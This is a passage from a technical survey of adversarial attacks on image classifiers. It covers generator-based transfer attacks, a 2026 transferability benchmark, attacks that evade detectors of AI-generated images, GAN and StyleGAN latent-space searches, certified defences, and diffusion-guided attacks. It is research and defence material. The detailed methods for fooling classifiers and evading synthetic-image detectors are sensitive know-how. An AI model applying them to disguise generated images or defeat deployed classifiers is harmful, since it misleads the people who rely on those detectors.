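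They compared the three losses at a limit of 10, using each of five classifiers in turn as the surrogate. On the surrogates themselves, every fooling rate was at least 96.5%. On the other classifiers, the average fooling rate was 73.5% for Poursaeed and colleagues' loss, 76.5% for the relativistic loss and 86.8% for feature separation.

The loss only partly explains why the generator's perturbations transfer. In a supplement, Nakka and Salzmann used the same feature loss in a ten-step PGD attack on each image. The attack worked nearly as well as the generator on the surrogates but averaged only 41.8% on other classifiers. One likely reason is that PGD can exploit quirks specific to one image and one network, whereas a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of images.

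The same pressure can make a generator repetitive. *NAT* reports that generators trained on feature losses put nearly the same pattern on every image. Nakka and Salzmann's attack left 424 of the 512 channels (filter outputs) in one VGG-16 layer largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, so the attack may fail on a classifier that makes little use of such textures.

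*NAT* trains a separate generator for each channel $j$ to increase $\|f_\ell^j(x) - f_\ell^j(x')\|_2^2$. It trains all 512 generators briefly, then fully trains the 40 that transfer best to a held-out classifier. With perturbations limited to 10, the top-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional classifiers 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for Nakka and Salzmann's attack. It fooled seven vision transformers, which process an image as patches, 25.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier generator.

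### Frequencies and self-supervised features

Another approach restricts the perturbation itself. Any image pattern is a sum of frequency components, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). If $T$ converts a perturbation $\delta$ into its components and $M$ is a mask that keeps some of them, a frequency restriction has the general form

$$\delta_M = T^{-1}\big(M \odot T(\delta)\big),$$

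where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attack then computes its loss on $x + \delta_M$. According to Wang and colleagues, Frequency-Aware Perturbation (FAP) concentrates on components that matter most to classifiers and that different models share. They list it among the generator attacks, although their description is of optimising a perturbation and mentions no trained generator. *NAT* also lists an attack called FACL, which adds a frequency-aware step to feature separation.

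Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, instead changed the surrogate. Their attack, dSVA, uses two vision transformers that learned without labels. DINO learned by matching different views of the same image, and MAE by filling in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO's features to capture overall shape and MAE's to capture local texture, so that disturbing both would affect more classifiers. The generator learns to lower

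$$\lambda \cos\big(S_D \odot F_D(x),\, S_D \odot F_D(x')\big) + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(S_M \odot F_M(x),\, S_M \odot F_M(x')\big).$$

Here $F_D$ and $F_M$ are features from the second-to-last layers of DINO and MAE, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The weights $S_D$ and $S_M$ are larger for patches that have more influence on the network's summary of the original image. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the generator must change the relative strengths of the features rather than scale them all by the same factor.

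Wu and colleagues tested dSVA at a perturbation limit of 10 on six convolutional classifiers, five transformers and one network of another type. The table shows average fooling rates for these networks and also includes six classifiers with adversarial training. CDA is Naseer and colleagues' attack.

| Attack and surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers and other | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
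| CDA, DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 42.8% | 49.3% |
| CDA, transformer trained with labels | 84.7% | 66.5% | 61.1% |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 67.3% | 73.3% |

Nearly all of dSVA's advantage over CDA on the transformers disappears when CDA also uses a transformer as its surrogate, instead of a convolutional network. The self-supervised features help more against convolutional and adversarially trained classifiers. Using both networks beat using either one alone by an average of 13.7 points.

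### The 2026 transferability benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes FAP, dSVA and the attacks by Naseer and colleagues and by Nakka and Salzmann. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-type images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional classifiers, four transformers and five defences: adversarial training, a denoiser, randomised smoothing and two methods that try to remove perturbations before classification. An attack succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from the true label.

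The table averages their results by type of target. CDTP is Naseer and colleagues' attack, and LTP is Nakka and Salzmann's. ADA trains a generator to disrupt attention maps and vary its perturbations, GE-AdvGAN modifies the gradients used to train an AdvGAN-style generator, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The attacks in the last four rows optimise each image separately.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional | Transformers | Defences | All 13 |
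|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDTP | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps of FGSM) | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
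| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

Feature separation, from 2021, is the strongest of the generator methods. It beats DSVA even on transformers, but Wu and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison. All seven generator methods beat the two basic iterative attacks on average, but the best modern per-image attacks, such as MEF and OPS, do better still. MEF looks for perturbations that keep working when they change slightly. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes gradients. It has the highest average of any per-image attack in the benchmark, ahead of the 86.4% for the attack that retrains its surrogate.

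One problem with these comparisons is that ResNet-50 may not have been every generator's surrogate. DSVA is designed to train against DINO and MAE instead. DSVA, ADA and GE-AdvGAN all did far better on VGG-16 (about 90%) than on ResNet-50 (about 70%), which would be odd if ResNet-50 had been their surrogate. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against comparing categories of attack, partly because an attacker can combine them. They also note that many recent per-image attacks gain transferability by computing many more gradients.

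The success rates against defences also overstate how well the generators work. Every generator method scored between 38% and 46% on the adversarially trained classifier, but so did I-FGSM, which barely transfers to most other models. Every wrong answer counts as a success, so many of these successes are probably mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

### Unlimited output, then projection

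Naseer and colleagues and Nakka and Salzmann let their generators output any image $G(x)$ and then, as in PGD, project it to within $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x + \varepsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \varepsilon))\big).$$

The outer clip keeps every pixel in the valid brightness range. For a pixel with value 120 and a limit of 10, the projection changes a generator output of 200 to 130 and an output of 40 to 110, but leaves an output of 123 unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues' scaling shrinks all changes by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes, whereas projection removes only the part of each change that exceeds the limit. If the raw output is far from the original almost everywhere, nearly every pixel changes by the full limit, much as in FGSM.

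During training, the surrogate receives only the projected image, and the loss has no term for how realistic the image looks before or after projection. Naseer and colleagues call their surrogate a "discriminator", but it is an ordinary classifier with fixed parameters and, unlike AdvGAN's discriminator, doesn't learn to tell real images from altered ones. The final image therefore looks realistic only because it is still close to a photograph, so its realism isn't evidence that the generator has learned to make natural images.

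How close the altered image stays to the original depends on the limit set on the perturbation. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 produces a change with an $L_2$ norm of about 24, which is larger than the norm of 19 when Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. A perturbation of this size usually leaves the object recognisable if it is spread evenly over the picture, but it can add a visible texture.

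### A recent test on detectors of generated images

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) examines how attacks transfer between classifiers that detect AI-generated images. It tests a trained attack network, Tricker, and two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, on four detectors and images from five image models. Without an attack, the detectors caught 90.4% of the generated images on average. When Tricker attacked the detector it had been trained against, the detection rate fell to 0.7%.

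Tricker usually still worked on images from models absent from its training data. The clearest exception was against the detector D³, which still caught 42.6% of BigGAN's images when Tricker was trained on images from the other four models.

Transfer between detectors was much less reliable and depended on the direction. When Tricker was trained against the detector RINE, the detector GramNet detected only 6.2% of the images. When Tricker was trained against GramNet, RINE detected 96.4%, about the same as with no attack. The two per-image attacks, MuMoDIG and MIG, transferred better than Tricker. Averaged over all pairs of different detectors, with images from the same model as in training, the detection rate was 51.1% for MuMoDIG and 45.8% for MIG, compared with 68.0% for Tricker.

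Tricker usually changed the images less than MuMoDIG and MIG did. Awad and colleagues penalised the size of Tricker's changes during training, whereas the other two attacks could change any pixel by up to 16/255. The reported FIDs compare the attacked images with the generated originals, so a lower value means that the attack changed the set less. They don't measure how closely the images resemble real photographs. Averaging the FIDs over the four detectors gives 8.6 for Tricker, 15.1 for MuMoDIG and 19.6 for MIG. For attacks on GramNet, however, Tricker had the highest FID, at 7.4, compared with 4.2 and 5.5 for the others.

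In the worst examples, Tricker left ring-like marks and turned a patch of sand slightly red, while the per-image attacks added noise and grid patterns across whole images. Choosing training images that transferred well did not make quality worse. Tricker transferred best when it was trained on images from the model VQDM, and it then also tended to make smaller changes to other models' images.

Ordinary image processing weakened Tricker more than it weakened the per-image attacks. After JPEG compression, the detector Tricker had trained against caught 32.2% of its images, compared with 0.5% for MIG and 2.8% for MuMoDIG. Compression also makes some transfer results hard to interpret, because it cut GramNet's detection rate from 93.5% to 0.5% without any attack.

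## Searching a GAN's latent space for unrestricted adversarial images

An attacker who has a GAN that already makes convincing images can search for a latent code whose image fools the target classifier, without having to stay close to a photograph. How realistic the image looks and whether its intended label is correct then depend on the GAN.

### Natural adversarial examples

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched near the code of an existing image $x$. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to estimate the code that would produce a given image. The inverter's training reduces the difference between an image and its reconstruction $G(I(x))$, and between a random code $z$ and the recovered code $I(G(z))$. The attack looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's top label, here written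 $f$:

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ such that } f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$, turns each into an image and runs the classifier on it. If none of the images changes the classifier's label, it widens the search radius by 0.01 and tries again. A second version, which starts with a wide radius and narrows it, is about four times as fast. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on classifiers such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

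The resulting edits are often easy to interpret. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" made LeNet, a small neural network, classify it as a "3". Zhao and colleagues also used the distance from $I(x)$ to $z^*$ to measure robustness. The average distance was 1.61 for LeNet, which was 98.7% accurate, and 1.24 for a random forest that was 90.5% accurate.

They tested how natural the images looked in a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants preferred the latent edits to FGSM's changes 78% of the time, though FGSM's images would have looked quite different with another $\varepsilon$. Participants thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. LeNet was the more accurate classifier and required larger moves in the latent space, which made the digits less convincing.

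The definition of $x^*$ requires the classifier's label to change but doesn't require the true label to stay the same. In the experiment on photographs of churches and towers, the attack turned "church" into "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and changing a tree into a tower, so a classifier that calls the result a tower may well be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves in latent space preserve the class, and that larger ones sometimes don't. The inverter can also let the attack succeed without moving the code, if the reconstruction $G(I(x))$ is poor enough to change the classifier's label.

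### Song and colleagues' attack, step by step

Song and colleagues searched for adversarial images without starting from an original image. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $G(z, y)$ takes a random code $z$ and a class $y$. An auxiliary classifier $c$ trains alongside the discriminator and learns to predict the class of real and generated images. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real and $c$ classifies as $y$, such as a convincing "3" when $y$ is 3. The GAN stays fixed after this training.

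To attack, they choose an intended class $y$ and a target class $t$, draw a random code $z^0$, and adjust a copy $z$ of it by gradient descent. Let $f_t$ be the probability that the target classifier gives to class $t$, and $c_y$ the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to class $y$. The search lowers $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where

$$L_0 = -\log f_t(G(z,y)),$$

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0\right),$$

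$$L_2 = -\log c_y(G(z,y)).$$

$L_0$ rewards fooling the target classifier. For an untargeted attack, it uses whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. $L_1$ keeps the code near its random starting point, because otherwise the search might end at the same image every time. $L_2$ rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the intended class.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the code has 100 entries, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\lambda_1$ is 100 and $\lambda_2$ is 0. At the start, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.01, so the total loss is 4.61. Moving ten entries by 0.5 each raises the probability to 0.9. $L_0$ falls to 0.11, and $L_1$ rises to $10 \times 0.4 / 100 = 0.04$, which adds 4 to the loss after multiplying by $\lambda_1$. The total loss falls to 4.11, so the move is just worthwhile.

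Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0 for the MNIST attacks, which removed $L_2$, so only the generator's training kept those digits in the intended class. They set $\lambda_2$ to 100 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA.

A noise-augmented variant adds a learned perturbation to the generated image:

$$G(z,y) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The array $\tau$ has one entry for each pixel value in the image, and the search adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. This limit was 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA but 0.3 on MNIST, which is large enough to be visible. If a lookup table of test images replaces the generator and $z$ is fixed, this variant becomes much like FGSM or PGD.

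### Why a small move in latent space can be enough

Song and colleagues apply the linear argument for FGSM to the latent code instead of the pixels. If the classifier's score is nearly a weighted sum of the code's $m$ entries, with weights of average size 1, moving every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction changes the score by about $\varepsilon m$.

A latent code usually has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, so there are fewer small changes to add up. However, the weights can be larger, because changing one entry alters many pixels at once. The argument also assumes an ideal generator that always produces an image of the intended class.

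For imperfect generators, they also argue from random matrices. If a matrix's entries are independent and bounded, small changes to its inputs have a limited average effect on each output. This limit is lower when there are few inputs and many outputs, as in a generator, than when there are many inputs and few outputs, as in a classifier. A small change to the latent vector should therefore be more likely to cause a misclassification than to make the generator produce an image of the wrong class.

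This second argument is weak, and human labels are better evidence. Neighbouring pixels in a generated image tend to change together, so the entries aren't independent. A small average change per pixel also doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, since changing a few pixels can turn a "3" into a "5".

### Success rates and human judgements

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. For each digit and each classifier, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images without added noise and asked five crowd workers to label each one. The majority chose the intended digit for 86.6% of images made against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 88.8% of those made against Kolter and Wong's. For the digit "1", the rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The majority was correct on 99.6% of ordinary MNIST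 digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain the lower rates.

Unlike PGD's success rates, these are the share of returned images that people assign to the intended class. Every returned image fools the classifier, because the search draws new starting codes until the classifier makes a mistake. An ideal generator would score 100% using random codes and no search. Kolter and Wong's classifier gets 1.8% of ordinary test digits wrong, so about one random code in 55 would fool it. The rates therefore mostly measure how reliably the GAN draws the intended digit during a search for images that fool the classifier.

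PGD can reach similar success rates if it is allowed larger changes. It fooled the first classifier on 86.0% of images with changes limited to 0.31, and the second on 83.5% with changes limited to 0.2. Song and colleagues also paired adversarial digits with untouched ones and asked people to pick out the adversarial digit. For the first classifier, people picked out PGD's digits 92.9% of the time and the GAN's 76.8% of the time. For the second, they picked out the GAN's digits 78.2% of the time, about nine points less than PGD's. The latent search produced more realistic digits than PGD, but people could still usually tell them from real ones.

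They also attacked three adversarially trained classifiers, this time with a chosen target class. The table compares the results with those of PGD, whose attacks were untargeted and stayed within a fixed limit.

| Dataset | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

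Adding noise made little difference on MNIST but helped the images transfer to other classifiers. Images made against the adversarially trained MNIST classifier, excluding those that people judged invalid, lowered the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier from 98.2% to 84.3% without noise and to 63.0% with it.

### Why the certificates still hold

A certificate for a digit $x$ with label $y$ guarantees that the classifier returns $y$ for every image within a stated distance of $x$. At a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the certificates guaranteed that no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of digits for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The GAN's attacks succeed far more often, but they don't contradict the guarantee, because the generated images aren't within 0.1 of a certified digit. Song and colleagues also say that the defence isn't broken.

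Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured this distance for their GAN's images. They picked ten that looked similar to training digits and compared them with the whole training set. The nearest match was still 0.838 away in the $L_\infty$ norm. A newly handwritten digit would probably be far from the training set too, since a slightly shifted stroke can turn a black pixel white.

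An attacker who isn't limited to small perturbations can therefore avoid the guarantee. Certifying the generated image wouldn't help, because if the classifier labels a generated "3" as an "8", the certificate would show only that nearby images get the same label.

### Retraining the generator

Searching for codes is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead retrained the generator so that almost any random code would produce an adversarial image. They first trained an ordinary class-conditional GAN. They then copied its generator and trained the copy, $G_a$, to lower

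$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\,H\big(f(G_a(z,y)),\,t\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\|G(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\|_2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the target class. The second term keeps each image close to the one the original generator $G$ makes from the same code, apart from a small amount of random noise $\rho$. After training, AT-GAN made 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes.

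AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time against four MNIST classifiers adversarially trained with PGD, while the latent search succeeded 44.5% to 87.8% of the time. But Wang and colleagues assumed that each image showed the class they had requested and did not have anyone label the images, so some of the successes may be digits that the classifier identified correctly.

They also argue that AT-GAN's images have nearly the same distribution as real ones. Their proof treats a small distance between images as a small difference between probability densities. If images lie on a thin data manifold, a tiny shift can move all of them off it, and the two distributions then don't overlap. AT-GAN's high success rate, like AdvGAN's, is hard to reconcile with a close match. The main empirical support is a set of two-dimensional plots in which AT-GAN's digits form separate clusters by class, as real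 digits do. This shows that the classes remain distinct, but it is only a rough check on the distribution.

Dunn and colleagues also started from a trained GAN, but they kept its discriminator in the training instead of penalising distance from the original output. This lets the images change freely as long as the discriminator classifies them as realistic. The adversarial loss and the discriminator's loss conflict, as they do in AdvGAN. When they trained a generator from scratch on both, the gradients of the two losses became nearly opposite. The conflict was much weaker when they started from a trained GAN.

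To further stop the attack from ruining the images, they designed the combined loss to give little extra reward once the classifier is wrong about an image. They also used this loss in only 10% of training steps in the main MNIST experiments, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest.

In the untargeted attack, people assigned the intended digit to 80% of the images that fooled Kolter and Wong's classifier. When shown a generated digit beside a real one, they mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues' images. Retraining therefore produced images of similar quality with much less computation per image.

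The main advantage is that the generator can adapt to a defence. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on 80,000 new adversarial digits and then retrained the GAN against it. After more than 30 rounds, the GAN could still learn to fool the classifier on most images. The same kind of defence quickly stopped Song and colleagues' search, which uses a fixed GAN. However, crowd workers didn't label the digits from these later rounds, and some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been correct classifications of badly drawn digits.

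The method preserved image quality less well on ImageNet. Within 40 steps of retraining, BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet classes, fooled the classifier on over 99% of images in the untargeted attack. In targeted attacks, its Inception Score (an automatic measure of quality and variety, where higher is better) typically fell from 70 to 12.

### Editing StyleGAN's inputs

StyleGAN gives an attacker more control over what changes. It converts the latent code into style variables $s$, which it applies at every layer along with random noise $\eta$. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the style variables control the camera's viewpoint in the first layers, the furniture in the middle layers, and colours and materials in the last layers. The noise affects only fine details.

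Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, applied targeted FGSM steps to these inputs instead of to pixels:

$$s \leftarrow s - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(f(G(s,\eta)),\,t)\big).$$

The update for $\eta$ has the same form but uses its own step size. For an untargeted attack, $t$ is the class to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability for the original image. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, untargeted attacks took an average of 6.8 steps when they changed the style and 3.7 when they changed the noise. The attack can also start from a real photograph, once it has found style and noise values that closely reproduce the photograph.

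In the user study, three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images. The majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style edits and 99.7% of the noise edits, or 99.2% overall. When asked whether images were real or generated, workers called 74.7% of unedited StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise edits and 70.8% of the style edits.

So the attack made StyleGAN's images only slightly less convincing. It's harder to tell how those images compare with photographs, because Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many of the study's 2,400 real images the workers called real.

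The labelling test didn't cover the attack on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Some of the attack's edits removed men's beards or made women's faces look more masculine. People would also use these features to label the faces, so the correct label may have become less clear.

### Training classifiers on the edited images

Adversarial training on bounded perturbations often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on their StyleGAN edits instead, that accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. They trained only on edited images that had fooled the classifier within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic ones.

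Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared this training with other defences in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*. A classifier trained on PGD images had only 81.2% accuracy on clean LSUN images. It was more accurate than the StyleGAN-trained classifier under PGD attack (56.7% versus 39.4%), but much less accurate on average (15.3% versus 43.0%) under three attacks that neither had trained on: spatial distortion, recolouring and perceptual changes.

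A classifier that distinguishes cars from cats also improved on photographs from a different source, from 91.4% to 92.0%. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute such gains to images that stay on the data manifold. The gains on clean images are small. The experiments also didn't include a classifier trained on unedited StyleGAN images, so some of the improvement may come from having more training images.

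They also trained classifiers on Song and colleagues' images, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. They think this is because those images are further from the manifold. Incorrect labels are another possible reason. Crowd workers had rejected roughly one in ten to one in six of the images, and training on the rejected images with their intended labels would teach the classifier mistakes.

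Researchers also disagree about which edits are safe to train on. Gowal and colleagues limited their StyleGAN training to fine changes because coarse ones might change the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse changes don't alter labels such as gender. But beards disappeared in their earlier experiment, which suggests that Gowal and colleagues were right to be concerned.

### Later searches in latent space

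More recent attacks have tried to search the latent space with less access to the classifier. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier method, Latent-HSJA, that searches StyleGAN2's latent space using only the classifier's decisions. Latent-HSJA needs fewer than 20,000 queries, whereas an earlier unrestricted attack needed hundreds of thousands. According to the 2026 paper, three problems remain: the latent space has too few dimensions, reconstructions of real images contain errors, and a GAN trained on faces is of little use for other subjects.

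*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, so it does not need a specialised GAN. The autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array, then reconstructs the image from that array. The attack produces smoother changes than pixel-based attacks. It also sets a soft limit on the change in pixels, so it is partly a return to bounded perturbations.

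### On-manifold adversarial examples

The usual explanation for why latent attacks look natural is that they stay on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made this idea precise. Let $p$ be the true distribution of images and labels. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ is an altered version $\tilde x$, still on the manifold, for which

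$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x)\ \text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

In other words, $\tilde x$ is an image that could occur in the data, and $y$ is still its most probable label. To find such images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, encoded an image, and searched for a small change to its code that made the classifier mislabel the decoded image.

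They first used FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, to test whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked letters with PGD and found the closest valid version of each attacked letter in the same font. The closest version was nearly always the original letter, so the attack had moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, using an approximate manifold. Images from their latent attack stayed closer to this manifold.

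The result confirms that PGD leaves the manifold in a perpendicular direction, but most pixel changes would do the same. The transformations in FONTS have only six degrees of freedom, while each image has 784 pixels, so a random change to the pixels would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also found that on-manifold attacks succeed less often as a classifier trains on more images, while ordinary attacks succeed about as often. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are essentially ordinary test errors.

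### What happens with a perfect generator

If this is right, a very accurate classifier should have few on-manifold adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with drawings of curves that either cross themselves or don't. They wrote the program that draws the curves, so every code gives a valid image, and they could recompute the true label after each change. Their classifier reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million drawings.

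A PGD attack that changed the pixels too little to notice easily reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The same kind of attack on the latent codes reduced it only to 94.8%, even at the most effective of nine sizes. Larger changes to the codes often changed the true label or made the drawing easier to classify. The remaining errors tended to be on drawings in which people would also find it hard to see whether the curve crossed itself.

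This is one simple task with far more training data than most classifiers get, so classifiers of photographs probably have more on-manifold errors. Still, the contrast with the GAN attacks is large. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks on an approximate manifold succeed more often than attacks that leave it, though it notes that true on-manifold examples are hard to obtain. A likely reason for the difference is that a GAN only approximates the data manifold, so an attack can exploit images that the GAN produces but the true distribution doesn't contain.

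There is direct evidence that generators make such images. Stutz and colleagues say that some of their altered letters were not on the true manifold and that most of their altered CelebA faces weren't very realistic. People could also tell most of Song and colleagues' digits from real ones.

Selecting images that fool a classifier makes the problem worse, because it also selects the generator's mistakes. If a GAN generated the wrong digit 1% of the time and a classifier mislabeled 2% of the other images, about a third of the images whose label differed from the intended digit would be the GAN's mistakes. Dunn and colleagues found a similar proportion before they retrained their GAN, when only 66% of the images that appeared to fool the classifier showed the intended digit.

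Even with a perfect generator, the selected images in each class wouldn't be distributed like real images of that class. When generating 3s, for example, the attacker keeps only those the classifier gets wrong, and such 3s are a small and unusual share of real ones.

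## Steering diffusion models towards misclassified images

Since 2023, most new unrestricted attacks have used diffusion models instead of GANs. One reason is that diffusion models draw varied subjects, such as ImageNet's, more convincingly. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) gives a second reason, specific to attacks. A GAN's generator learns to turn random codes into images, and an attack pushes the code outside the range that training covered. The code is also short, so a modest change can spoil the image or turn it into another class. With a diffusion model, the attacker can make a tiny change at each of many steps, and the later steps repair some of the damage.

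Denoising also hinders the attacker, because it removes adversarial changes along with other noise. Dai and colleagues say that earlier diffusion attacks inserted PGD steps, which had to be large and so reduced image quality.

The AdvDiff paper compares its attack with Song and colleagues' GAN search. Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time and the GAN search 96.8%. When twenty participants looked for MNIST digits that showed the wrong class, they flagged 425 of 1,000 from the GAN but only 102 of 1,000 from AdvDiff. However, crowd workers in Song and colleagues' own study had rejected only about 11% to 15% of their digits, so the GAN in this test may have been a poor one.

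### Adversarial images as samples from a product

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, derive a diffusion attack from the same objective as older attacks. Suppose an attacker wants an image $x$ that is close to a photograph $x_{\text{orig}}$ and that the classifier assigns to class $t$. Let $f_t(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to $t$. The attacker can minimise

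$$D(x, x_{\text{orig}}) - c\,\log f_t(x),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $c$ sets how much fooling the classifier matters. Taking the exponential of minus this quantity turns low values into high probabilities:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; e^{-D(x,\,x_{\text{orig}})} \times f_t(x)^{c}.$$

The first factor is larger for images similar to the original, and the second is larger for images that fool the classifier. If $D$ is the squared $L_2$ distance, the first factor is a Gaussian centred on the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can draw samples from this product by running gradient descent on the objective and adding a suitable amount of random noise at each step, a method called Langevin Monte Carlo.

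The advantage of this view is that the first factor no longer has to come from a distance formula. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that any distribution centred on the original works, and that choosing one implicitly defines a distance. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a diffusion model on the original photograph alone, so that the model assigns high probability to variations of that photograph. AdvDiff uses a diffusion model conditioned on the intended class $y$, so the first factor is $p(x \mid y)$ and the attack needs no original photograph.

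The remaining problem is to sample from the product with a diffusion model. Let $k$ be the number of the denoising step, since $t$ already stands for the target class. An ordinary step draws $x_{k-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Zhang and colleagues divide the second factor evenly among the $T$ steps, so each one gets $f_t^{\,c/T}$. Classifiers expect clean images, so they apply the classifier to the model's current estimate of the finished picture,

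$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\hat n}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}},$$

where $\hat n$ is the network's estimate of the noise. This is the formula for adding noise, solved for $x_0$.

Now let $g$ be the gradient of $\log f_t(\hat x_0)$ with respect to $x_{k-1}$, taken at the mean. Close to the mean, the logarithm of the second factor is roughly a straight line with slope $(c/T)\,g$. Adding it to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

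$$-\frac{\|x_{k-1}-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \frac{c}{T}\,g\cdot(x_{k-1}-\mu_k) \;=\; -\frac{\left\|x_{k-1}-\mu_k-\frac{c}{T}\sigma_k^2\,g\right\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The result is another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $\mu_k + \frac{c}{T}\sigma_k^2\,g$. So the attack is ordinary denoising, except that each step adds a multiple of the classifier's gradient $g$ to the mean. If $c/T$ is 1, $\sigma_k$ is 0.1 and the gradient for some pixel is 3, that pixel's mean rises by 0.03. In a later step with $\sigma_k = 0.01$, the same gradient would raise it by only 0.0003.

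This is approximate because the straight line is accurate only for small changes, and because classifying intermediate estimates of the picture isn't the same as classifying the finished picture. Even exact sampling wouldn't guarantee that people see class $y$, because the product only gives more probability to images for which both factors are high.

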